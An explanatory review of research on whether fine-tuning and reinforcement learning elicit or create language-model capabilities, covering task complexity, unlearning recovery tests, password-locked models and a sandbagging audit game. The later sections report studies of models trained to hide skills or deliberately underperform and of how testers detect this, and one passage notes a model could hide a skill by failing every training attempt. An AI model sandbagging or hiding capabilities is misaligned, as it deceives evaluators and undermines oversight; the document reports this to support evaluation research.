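The idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing knowledge is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who made a pretrained model into a strong instruction-follower with 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users.

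Other researchers supported the hypothesis by training very few parameters, or by writing prompts that got untuned models to follow instructions. Critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more fine-tuning than the hypothesis seems to allow. Chen and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which counts knowledge as superficial only if adjusting the model's final layer is enough to bring it out. Adjusting that layer was not enough for reasoning tasks.

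Much of this dispute was about words, because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced these terms with a quantity, the length of a program.

### Task complexity

They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as

C(T_δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably be very long, since it would need code to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. A program that can use a model with parameters θ may be much shorter. Its minimum length is the conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ). The amount of information the model contains about the task is the difference between the minimum length without the model and the minimum length with it.

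On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many tasks with a high C(T_δ) have a low C(T_δ | θ). A low C(T_δ | θ) isn't enough by itself. A few lines of code can multiply numbers of any length, so a short program that gets a model to multiply wouldn't show that the model already knew how. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no practical way to estimate C(T_δ), so for school mathematics they assume that no short program can do the task without a model.

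They looked for short programs that adapt three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). The programs were Python scripts of three kinds:

- Some scripts contain a prompt with a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task. The script uses the model to decompress the prompt, then puts it before each question.
- Others contain training examples. The script decompresses one batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next.
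- The rest contain the finished parameters of a LoRA adapter. In one variant, training also chooses the rank and the number of bits per parameter.

The scripts with training examples are much like Alice's message to Bob, but they must also include the questions and the training recipe. Program length therefore counts choices that EDL leaves out, such as which single example to train on.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many settings and kept only the programs that no other program matched or beat on both length and score. The shortest used prompts, the medium-length ones used training examples, and the longest used adapters. Chen and colleagues' method of training only the final layer produced longer, less accurate programs, which suggests that their test underestimated how easily models can reason.

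On GSM8K, the untuned models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits brought the larger Olmo3 to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many for another 6 points. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. Instruction following took more bits, and the models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

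Most of the length of the shortest programs is probably ordinary code. The script for loading a model and applying a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program and the translation program both use this script, their compressed prompts take up only 654 and 288 bits. A more compact programming language would shorten the script without changing how much information the model had to be given. In theory, switching languages changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large compared with a few hundred bits.

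### What post-training does to program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared versions of the same models at different stages of training. The best program they found for a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of the GSM8K problems, and the best one for the pretrained model solved 67.6%. The pretrained model needed a program of 5 million bits (about 600 kilobytes) to reach that score, and one of 25 million bits (about 3 megabytes) to reach its best score on instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) brought hardly any further improvement, though the paper's conclusion gives this figure as less than a kilobyte.

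The largest reduction was for SmolLM3 on GSM8K, where the pretrained model needed a program of 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes, to reach its best score. This is almost exactly the size of 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program was evidently a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. A program that instead contained the training data and repeated the training should produce the same model and be over 1,000 times shorter, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest training dataset at about 30 million bits. The drop from gigabytes to about a kilobyte therefore partly reflects an inefficient way of storing the fine-tuned model. The reductions for Olmo3-7B, by factors of about 500 and 2,500, are more informative.

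Post-training had also included the training data for both tests, so the developers had already supplied some of the information that a program for the pretrained model must contain, much as teaching a model multiplication first reduced the information it needed later. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop, and they ran further experiments on translation and another language task to separate the two effects.

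### Why a search can't find the minimum

If a 4,358-bit program works, the shortest working program is at most 4,358 bits long. Proving that no shorter program works would require ruling out every one of them. There are about 10³⁰ programs of exactly 100 bits, and in general nobody can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Task complexity is therefore uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can calculate it for every task. The same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

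The same limit applies in practice to parameter counts. An adapter with 13 parameters at 16 bits each has 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², possible settings. A training run tries very few of them, so a good setting may exist even if the run fails. With reinforcement learning, TinyLoRA reached 91% using 13 parameters. The same adapter reached only 83% when trained on worked solutions, and someone who had tried only that method would have concluded that 91% required at least a hundred times as many parameters.

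Other search methods may lower the figures again. With so few numbers to adjust, a trainer doesn't need to calculate how each one affects the loss. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting based on how earlier ones scored. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a robot-control model to change how high the robot carries an object, and compares reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search. The robot study also extends the method beyond mathematics, the only area Morris and colleagues drew conclusions about.

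Finding a small adapter that works is much stronger evidence than finding only a large one. Once somebody has found 13 numbers that work, they can publish them in a line of text, and anyone with the same model and the TinyLoRA code can use them without repeating the training. If the smallest known adapter has a million parameters, a better method may still find one with 13.

Researchers can show that a small change isn't enough only if they know what information the model lacks. Suppose a model has never seen a list of 100 random seven-digit codes. Each code carries about 23 bits, so the list carries about 2,300. An adapter that holds 208 bits could supply no more than about nine of the codes, whatever the training method. This argument works because the codes are random and the model has had no chance to learn them. With a real skill, researchers are still trying to find out whether the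 model already has the information.

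## Does reinforcement learning bring out capabilities or create them?

Reinforcement learning can bring out existing capabilities or create new ones. In many studies, it mainly makes a model more reliable at problems the model could already solve occasionally. But in some controlled experiments, it has produced methods that the starting model never used in a thousand attempts. We therefore can't infer which happened just from knowing that a model was trained with rewards. We also can't infer it from the small amount of information in each score, because that information adds up over millions of attempts.

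### What one score can carry

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and the trainer supplies only a score for each. Research on reasoning mostly uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Alice could send Bob such a training run very cheaply. With the same model, questions and random seed, Bob can generate every attempt himself, so she only has to send the scores. If the model passes with probability p, the average cost of a score under the best code is

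H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Bits in a pass | Bits in a fail | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The average never exceeds 1 bit. When success is rare, most attempts carry almost nothing, like the misses in the submarine game.

Both the misreading model and the non-multiplying model could learn from such scores. Asked for 6 # 7, each passes about one time in eight. An ideal misreading model needs only one pass to learn the task, while the non-multiplying model has to start guessing again at the next product. With enough guesses, rewards can therefore teach it a times table it never had, even though nobody shows it a right answer. Rewards would not be a practical way to teach a random seven-digit code, because the model would have to guess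 about ten million times to earn its first reward.

In practice, the training algorithm may learn nothing from a question if every attempt at it fails. GRPO, a common choice, has the model make a group of attempts at each question and favours those that score above the group's average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all the attempts fail, none is above average, so the question adds nothing to the reward signal. With a 1% success rate and groups of eight, this happens in about 92% of groups. It would also happen if a model hid a skill by deliberately failing every attempt.

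On this accounting, a model may write thousands of tokens for each bit of information it receives, which explains the title of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Beren Millidge's blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that the method works anyway because every one of those bits concerns success at the task. Millidge admits that this explanation, which is similar to that of Morris and colleagues, is speculative. Millidge still thinks that rewards can change a model only a little, which is why developers often mid-train it first on text resembling the target task, until it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. If so, much of the teaching may happen before reinforcement learning begins.

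### Reweighting what the model already does

Trainers often penalise a model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Li and Liu use a standard result to show what this does. Let p₀(y|x) be the base model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, R(x,y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

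where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a pass-or-fail reward, this multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). If β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A success rate of 1% then becomes 99.6%, one in a million becomes 2%, and one in a billion becomes 0.002%. Put in bits, a behaviour that costs 14.4 bits under the base model ends up at even odds, and anything cheaper becomes the usual response.

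So a huge gain on a test can come from reweighting alone. The formula can't mark where reweighting ends, however, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability. Li and Liu therefore use accessible support, what the model can in practice produce within a stated budget, to distinguish four situations:

- **Well-covered behaviour.** The model already produces it under ordinary sampling, and the demonstrations or preferences used in training cover it well. Training only makes it more dependable.
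- **Rare behaviour.** A single attempt seldom shows it, but many attempts do. Training can make it common, which is easily mistaken for a new capability.
- **Behaviour behind barriers.** Success needs a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling almost never completes it.
- **Unsupported behaviour.** Neither the model's attempts nor the demonstrations ever contain it, so there is nothing to reward or imitate. The model needs new information or a different learning process.

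Li and Liu count the first two as elicitation. Getting past a barrier requires either changing how the model generates attempts, such as by adding a search that saves promising partial solutions, or scoring intermediate steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It gets all ten right about once in ten billion attempts. If the trainer scores each step separately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. The ten correct choices carry 33 bits in both cases, but scoring each step makes that information practical to obtain.

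### Why the boundary moves with the budget

To measure what a model can solve, researchers usually use pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.001, this chance is 0.1% with one attempt, 23% with 256, 64% with 1,024 and 98% with 4,096.

Suppose training raises this success rate to 90%. A researcher who had allowed the base model 256 attempts would probably say training created the capability, while one who had allowed 4,096 would almost certainly say training elicited it. A claim that training created a capability is therefore incomplete unless it states the base model's budget, meaning the number of attempts and the permitted length of each. The length matters in several of the experiments below.

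### When the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for elicitation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

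On the AIME mathematics exam, the base model solved nearly every problem that the model trained with reinforcement learning solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions raised performance at every number of attempts (k).

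Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution on 24 of 25 GSM8K problems, and on five of six AIME problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

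The evidence that the two curves cross is weaker. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, showed a statistically supported lead at small k and loss at large k. With limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one model met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Small tests make it easy to mistake noise for a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's reach partly because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, but on a 30-problem exam that would be a difference of one problem.

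Token limits can also distort the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, and its trained counterpart in 12.2%. Yang then gave four trained models 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, but the results didn't support a loss for the two with 7 billion. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in four ways with GRPO. All four versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a version with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. So some small models do fall behind their base models after reinforcement learning, but this isn't true of models in general. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also reports that the base and trained models' curves crossed on AIME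 at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion.

Yang's data also show where the reweighting formula fails. The formula predicts that two problems with the same initial success rate will have the same rate after training. A base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The formula treats each prompt separately, but in a real network all prompts share parameters, and training on some problems can damage performance on others.

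Of the problems the base model had solved, 2 to 3% accounted for the losses at large k. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Many other hard problems became easier. Pass@k can therefore fall even when the trained model solves new problems, if it loses more than it gains. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on hard problems can help a model solve problems it couldn't before while making it forget easier ones.

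Two studies that examined more than scores found that reinforcement learning made fairly small changes. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but did not reshape how it internally represented errors in arithmetic. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing a small fraction of a base model's token choices was enough to keep most of the gain from reinforcement learning. But increasing the probability of the base model's most likely responses did not consistently reproduce the gain on AIME, so "sharpening" may be too simple a description even where the change is small.

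### Combining skills the model already has

The other side of the dispute often cites ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning for unusually long. They reported solutions that the base model had not reached under extensive sampling. When Yang retested the public 1.5-billion-parameter model on the new problems, it was one of the two that fell behind their base models, at somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. This counts against the claim that the training generally expanded the range of problems the model could solve. It doesn't refute the reported solutions, since a model can gain the ability to solve some problems while losing it for others.

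Artificial tasks provide cleaner evidence. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function altered a string of letters and had a meaningless name. They then used reinforcement learning on problems where the model had to apply one function to the output of another, and tested it on functions left out of this second stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never trained on chains that long.

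Reinforcement learning on single functions produced almost no such improvement. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct solutions, also produced almost none and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three. On chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that other studies missed this kind of learning because they averaged over problems the base model could already solve.

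Results in ordinary mathematics also suggest that whether a model learns to combine skills depends on whether training rewards combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required two of them together. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

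In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a more pessimistic result. They taught versions of a small Qwen model to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system by reasoning forwards from the start of a calculation, backwards from its result, or both. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model taught both strategies scored 95.7%, because it had learned when to use each. The models taught only one scored 58.3% and 50.8%, and neither developed the other strategy. Reinforcement learning also failed to teach a model to chain several problems together unless the model had already seen chains of two.

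This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings, but the two studies began with chains of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two, and their model must have solved some of them, or it would have had no rewards to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three to five, and without practice on shorter ones, their model may have succeeded too rarely to learn. Llama's pretraining data may also have contained many nested functions, in which case reinforcement learning brought out a general habit of composition and applied it to new material.

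To remove that doubt, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled the pretraining as well. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time, such as turning "bae" into "bc" and then "bc" into "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it only for reaching the right final symbol in at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems step by step.

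The model gradually found valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused them. With 16 attempts, it solved problems from the two hardest levels, while the pretrained model had solved none of 32 such problems with 1,024 attempts each. Shortcuts emerged readily only if the pretraining data contained simplifying steps in sequence. The same share of such steps scattered through the data was not enough.

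A test with Qwen3-4B gave a similar result. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, and it solved 39 of 40 problems short enough to finish this way within the token limit. At four harder levels, where working gate by gate would exceed the limit, it rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at those levels with only 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. It also used one type of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

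This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can create a new method rather than select an existing one. But the starting models knew the basic rules and failed because their solutions were too long. With a higher token limit, they might have solved many of the same problems without further training. Reinforcement learning created a shorter method, but whether it also created the capability to solve the problems depends on whether capability is judged under a limit on solution length.

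Adding a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning can help a model solve more problems. Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Written solutions contain far more information than scores on the same problems would, so the gain should be attributed to the combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not to rewards alone.

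### From attempts to bits

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on 5.3 million attempts to train R1-Zero to reason. Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt provides about one bit of information, for a total of 5.3 million bits. If only 1% of the attempts had succeeded, the scores would still have carried up to 430,000 bits. By comparison, the 800 medical identifiers in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment contain at most 18,600 bits. Even a weak signal could therefore carry more than enough information to teach a model something new. The model may absorb much less than these upper limits, as the experiments with tiny adapters suggest.

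Pass@k is a poor guide to how little information a capability needs. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. An ideal learner needs just 8.4 bits to select a behaviour that occurs at that rate. The 32 hardest problems in Abdulsalam and colleagues' first experiment went unsolved in at least 32,768 attempts, but that only puts their average success rate below about one in 11,000, which corresponds to 13 bits.

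Each additional bit of information needed to specify a behaviour doubles the number of attempts needed to find it by chance. A behaviour that requires 20 bits would take about a million attempts, but one worked example could supply those 20 bits. A developer might therefore sample a model thousands of times, see no sign of a dangerous skill, and release the model even though someone with the right example could easily elicit that skill.

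## How can hidden knowledge be told from missing knowledge?

The most direct test is to fine-tune a model on some facts and then ask about others that the training examples can't reveal. If the answers improve, the model probably knew those facts already. The test suits separate facts, such as dates, better than skills, because practice on one problem can teach a model to solve another. In experiments with deliberately hidden skills, a single good demonstration often restored them. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models with no deliberately hidden skills.

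### Training on some facts and testing on others

The model in the earlier example has 100 capital cities stored in its parameters but answers every geography question with "I don't know". A trainer fine-tunes it on 50 of the capitals and then asks about the other 50. Training on the fact that Paris is the capital of France doesn't supply the capital of Peru, so if the model now answers "Lima", that name must have been in its parameters before the fine-tuning.

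Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this design to check whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They count a fact as removed if the parameters no longer depend on it. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, and the model had learned that instead, unlearning should have led to the same parameters, apart from random variation. In symbols,

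I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, U(θ) stands for the parameters after unlearning, and I is mutual information. Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by fine-tuning.

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and sets of facts divided into five parts of 157 questions each. After unlearning all five parts, they retrained the model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. Their measure was

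recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

with both accuracies taken on the held-out questions. Retraining the original model too allows for any benefit from practising the question format.

For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of major events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested. RMU scrambles the model's internal representations, gradient difference raises the model's loss on the facts to forget while keeping it low on other text, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

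The results differed for the birth years of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again mostly hid the facts, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. The model had recovered little in those cases, since guessing among four options gives 25%.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that knowledge was removed, because a model could hide each fact separately, and retraining on some would then leave the rest hidden. To check whether the test works in such cases, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some birth years while still giving others. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress the chosen facts, so the knowledge stayed in the frozen part. Accuracy on the hidden birth years fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them raised accuracy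 on the held-out ones to 83%, close to the 82% for the birth years the model was meant to keep. This is reassuring, though the model may still have hidden the facts through one general mechanism rather than separately.

### How the training data can give the answers away

The held-out test works only if the training facts don't help with the test facts. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birth years by running the same training on a model that had never learned any of them. Its best accuracy across several learning rates and six passes through the data was 31.2%, which is close to what guessing would produce when only the best result is kept.

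Small leaks can change the result. In an early version of the study, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the facts after every unlearning method. Once the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

In other datasets, the links between training and test questions are subtler. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. The model predates the dataset, so it can't have known the answers, yet its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to patterns shared by the training and test questions. The dataset has ten questions per author,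 so some training questions may also have given clues to test questions about the same authors.

Someone testing an unlearning method on these questions could easily mistake the improvement for hidden knowledge. To avoid this, they can give the same training to a model that was never taught the facts and count only how much more the suspect model improves. Such a control is easy to make when the facts are invented. Real facts have probably appeared in every large model's pretraining data, so the control for those has to be a model trained on filtered data, like those of O'Brien and colleagues.

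The answer format also matters. Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned a biology subject and scored them in two ways. Accuracy returned to its original level when they scored the letter, A to D, to which the model gave the highest probability. It recovered less when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, especially after one of the two unlearning methods. A tester who used only letters would have overestimated how much usable knowledge came back.

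As a safeguard, they propose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may put into the model. They illustrate the problem with a 100-token prompt that another team had optimised to recover biology knowledge that a model had unlearned. With about 32,000 possible tokens at each position, the prompt could hold 100 × log2 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. They estimate that the model's correct answers required about 1,430 bits. The prompt could therefore have contained those answers, but this doesn't show that it did.

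By the same reasoning, recovery after a very small intervention is more convincing evidence that knowledge was hidden. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on a test of about 1,300 biology questions. Fine-tuning it on five examples of material it was supposed to keep raised its score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% scored before unlearning. Five examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of other questions. They might teach a guessing trick, but one such trick, always picking the longest answer, scored only 46% in O'Brien and colleagues' test.

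### Later tests of unlearning

Some newer methods do better on held-out questions. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained the model on two of five unlearned topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. We would expect this if the knowledge were gone, but also if each topic were hidden separately.

Training settings can decide the outcome. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes retraining on 10% or 30% of the forgotten material at three learning rates, and reports the largest recovery on the rest. Taking the maximum makes sense for testing whether any attack works. It also favors lucky results, so a control model that was never taught the material needs the same number of tries.

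Researchers also have to decide whether to compare gains or final scores. Suppose one model rises from 25% to 60% after retraining and another from 45% to 60%. The first has the larger gain, but both now answer the same share of questions correctly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) handles this by comparing methods at checkpoints where the models had almost the same accuracy before retraining.

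Unlearning can also damage a model's general ability to answer questions, which retraining then repairs. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods tend to either leave the knowledge recoverable or damage the model too much. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 methods and found that those with similar forgetting scores could change the model's internals very differently. Some hardly changed them, while others affected how the model processes general text about as much as how it processes text on the target subject. If a damaged model improves after retraining, a tester should check whether it has also improved on unrelated tasks.

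### Timing the recovery

Held-out tests are hard to build for skills. Deeb and Roger say their method can't assess whether a model has unlearned coding, because coding doesn't divide into independent pieces. If a model gets better at writing one program after training on another, it may just have learned to program a little better.

Testers can instead measure how fast a skill returns and compare this with a model that never had it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* includes such a comparison, using small models that write children's stories. The researchers trained some models on stories with plot twists and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Control models had never trained on such stories. The researchers then trained both kinds to write twists and recorded how often they did. One suppressed model started at the same level as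 the control:

| Training steps | Stories with a twist: suppressed model | Stories with a twist: control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Like the misreading and non-multiplying models, these two started with the same score but responded differently to training. The difference was clear after 30 steps and gone by 3,000, so a tester who checked only at the end would have missed it. The figures are rough. Nearly all the study's percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories.

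The same study restored a suppressed skill without retraining. It used small models that had been trained to count one letter in a string and then fine-tuned to count another. In some of them, deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the original letter. Choosing which neurons to delete takes some information about the task, but far less than a description of how to count. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" around the old skill.

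### Models locked with a password

To test elicitation methods properly, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) used password-locked models, which imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. They then tried to restore the hidden skills without using the password.

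On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a single letter, as the theory implies, and harder to memorise.

Unlocking one part of a task often unlocked the rest. The researchers fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from one part and tested them on the others. For mathematics, this worked as well as training on every kind of problem. Unlocking also carried over between mathematics and programming, and often between parts with different passwords, even though training with different passwords could have taught the model to keep the locks separate. On MMLU, the results varied by subject. The locks therefore behaved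 more like one shared switch than many separate ones.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the password lock harder to bypass by adding circuit breaking. This trains the model's internal representations, as well as its outputs, to differ when the password is missing (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

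Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting restored the hidden performance of models with and without circuit breaking, but steering didn't. On a programming task, only fine-tuning restored the circuit-broken model's skill, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't write the programs.

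### An audit with honest models in it

Researchers can use locked models to test whether a method restores a hidden skill, but to test whether it also detects hiding, they have to try it on honest models too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

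The red team had trained two of the five models to underperform. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many tasks, and Oak underperformed only on computer-security exercises. The other three had no such training, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion. The third was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

Without training the models, the blue team classified only one of the five, Oak, correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. Once allowed to fine-tune, the team trained models on one successful answer written by a stronger model. Cedar then improved so much, on so many tests, that the team classified it correctly. The team also correctly cleared one honest model but wrongly cleared Oak, so its final score was two out of five.

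The team ran out of time to train Oak on a security exercise. The researchers did this afterwards, and one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Training on a single example of the relevant task therefore fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models.

But honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to wrongly suspect it. The small Llama model that the team used as a trusted reference also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

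### Why improvement alone isn't proof of hiding

Fine-tuning can help even an honest model by showing it the expected format, encouraging it to work more carefully or teaching it something new. Oak's result shows that these effects can be mixed with the effect of removing sandbagging. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by about 35, so about 22 points of the demonstration's gain went beyond what the password restored.

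The procedure also made large gains more likely. The blue team trained for many passes over the one example and kept the version with the highest test score. Even if training had no effect, the best of several noisy scores would tend to be above the starting score.

False alarms are a bigger problem when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and training produces a large gain in all 50 and in a fifth of the other 950. That gives 50 true alarms and 190 false ones, so only about 21% of the models with large gains were sandbagging.

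Taylor and colleagues hoped that removing a model's sandbagging through training would also improve its performance on other tasks, while an honest model would improve only on the task it was trained on. This difference didn't hold, because training the honest reference model on one programming example raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training it on a reasoning example did.

They also added random noise to the parameters. Noise contains no information about a task, so it can't improve performance by teaching the model anything. For each task, they divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. The average ratio was 1.09 when the models were sandbagging and 1.04 when they weren't. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify individual cases of sandbagging.

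For many purposes, testers don't need to know whether a model was hiding a skill. If they want to know what the model can do, they can use its score after training, whether the gain came from sandbagging, a misunderstood format or ordinary learning. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging. The cause still matters for judging whether the model can be trusted, or how little information another person would need to get the same result.

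### When fine-tuning misses a real capability

A failed attempt at elicitation may have used too few examples. One demonstration would have revealed the programming skill of Greenblatt and colleagues' models, but not their full ability on MMLU. In a comparison that used very small models and an artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent as models locked by later fine-tuning.

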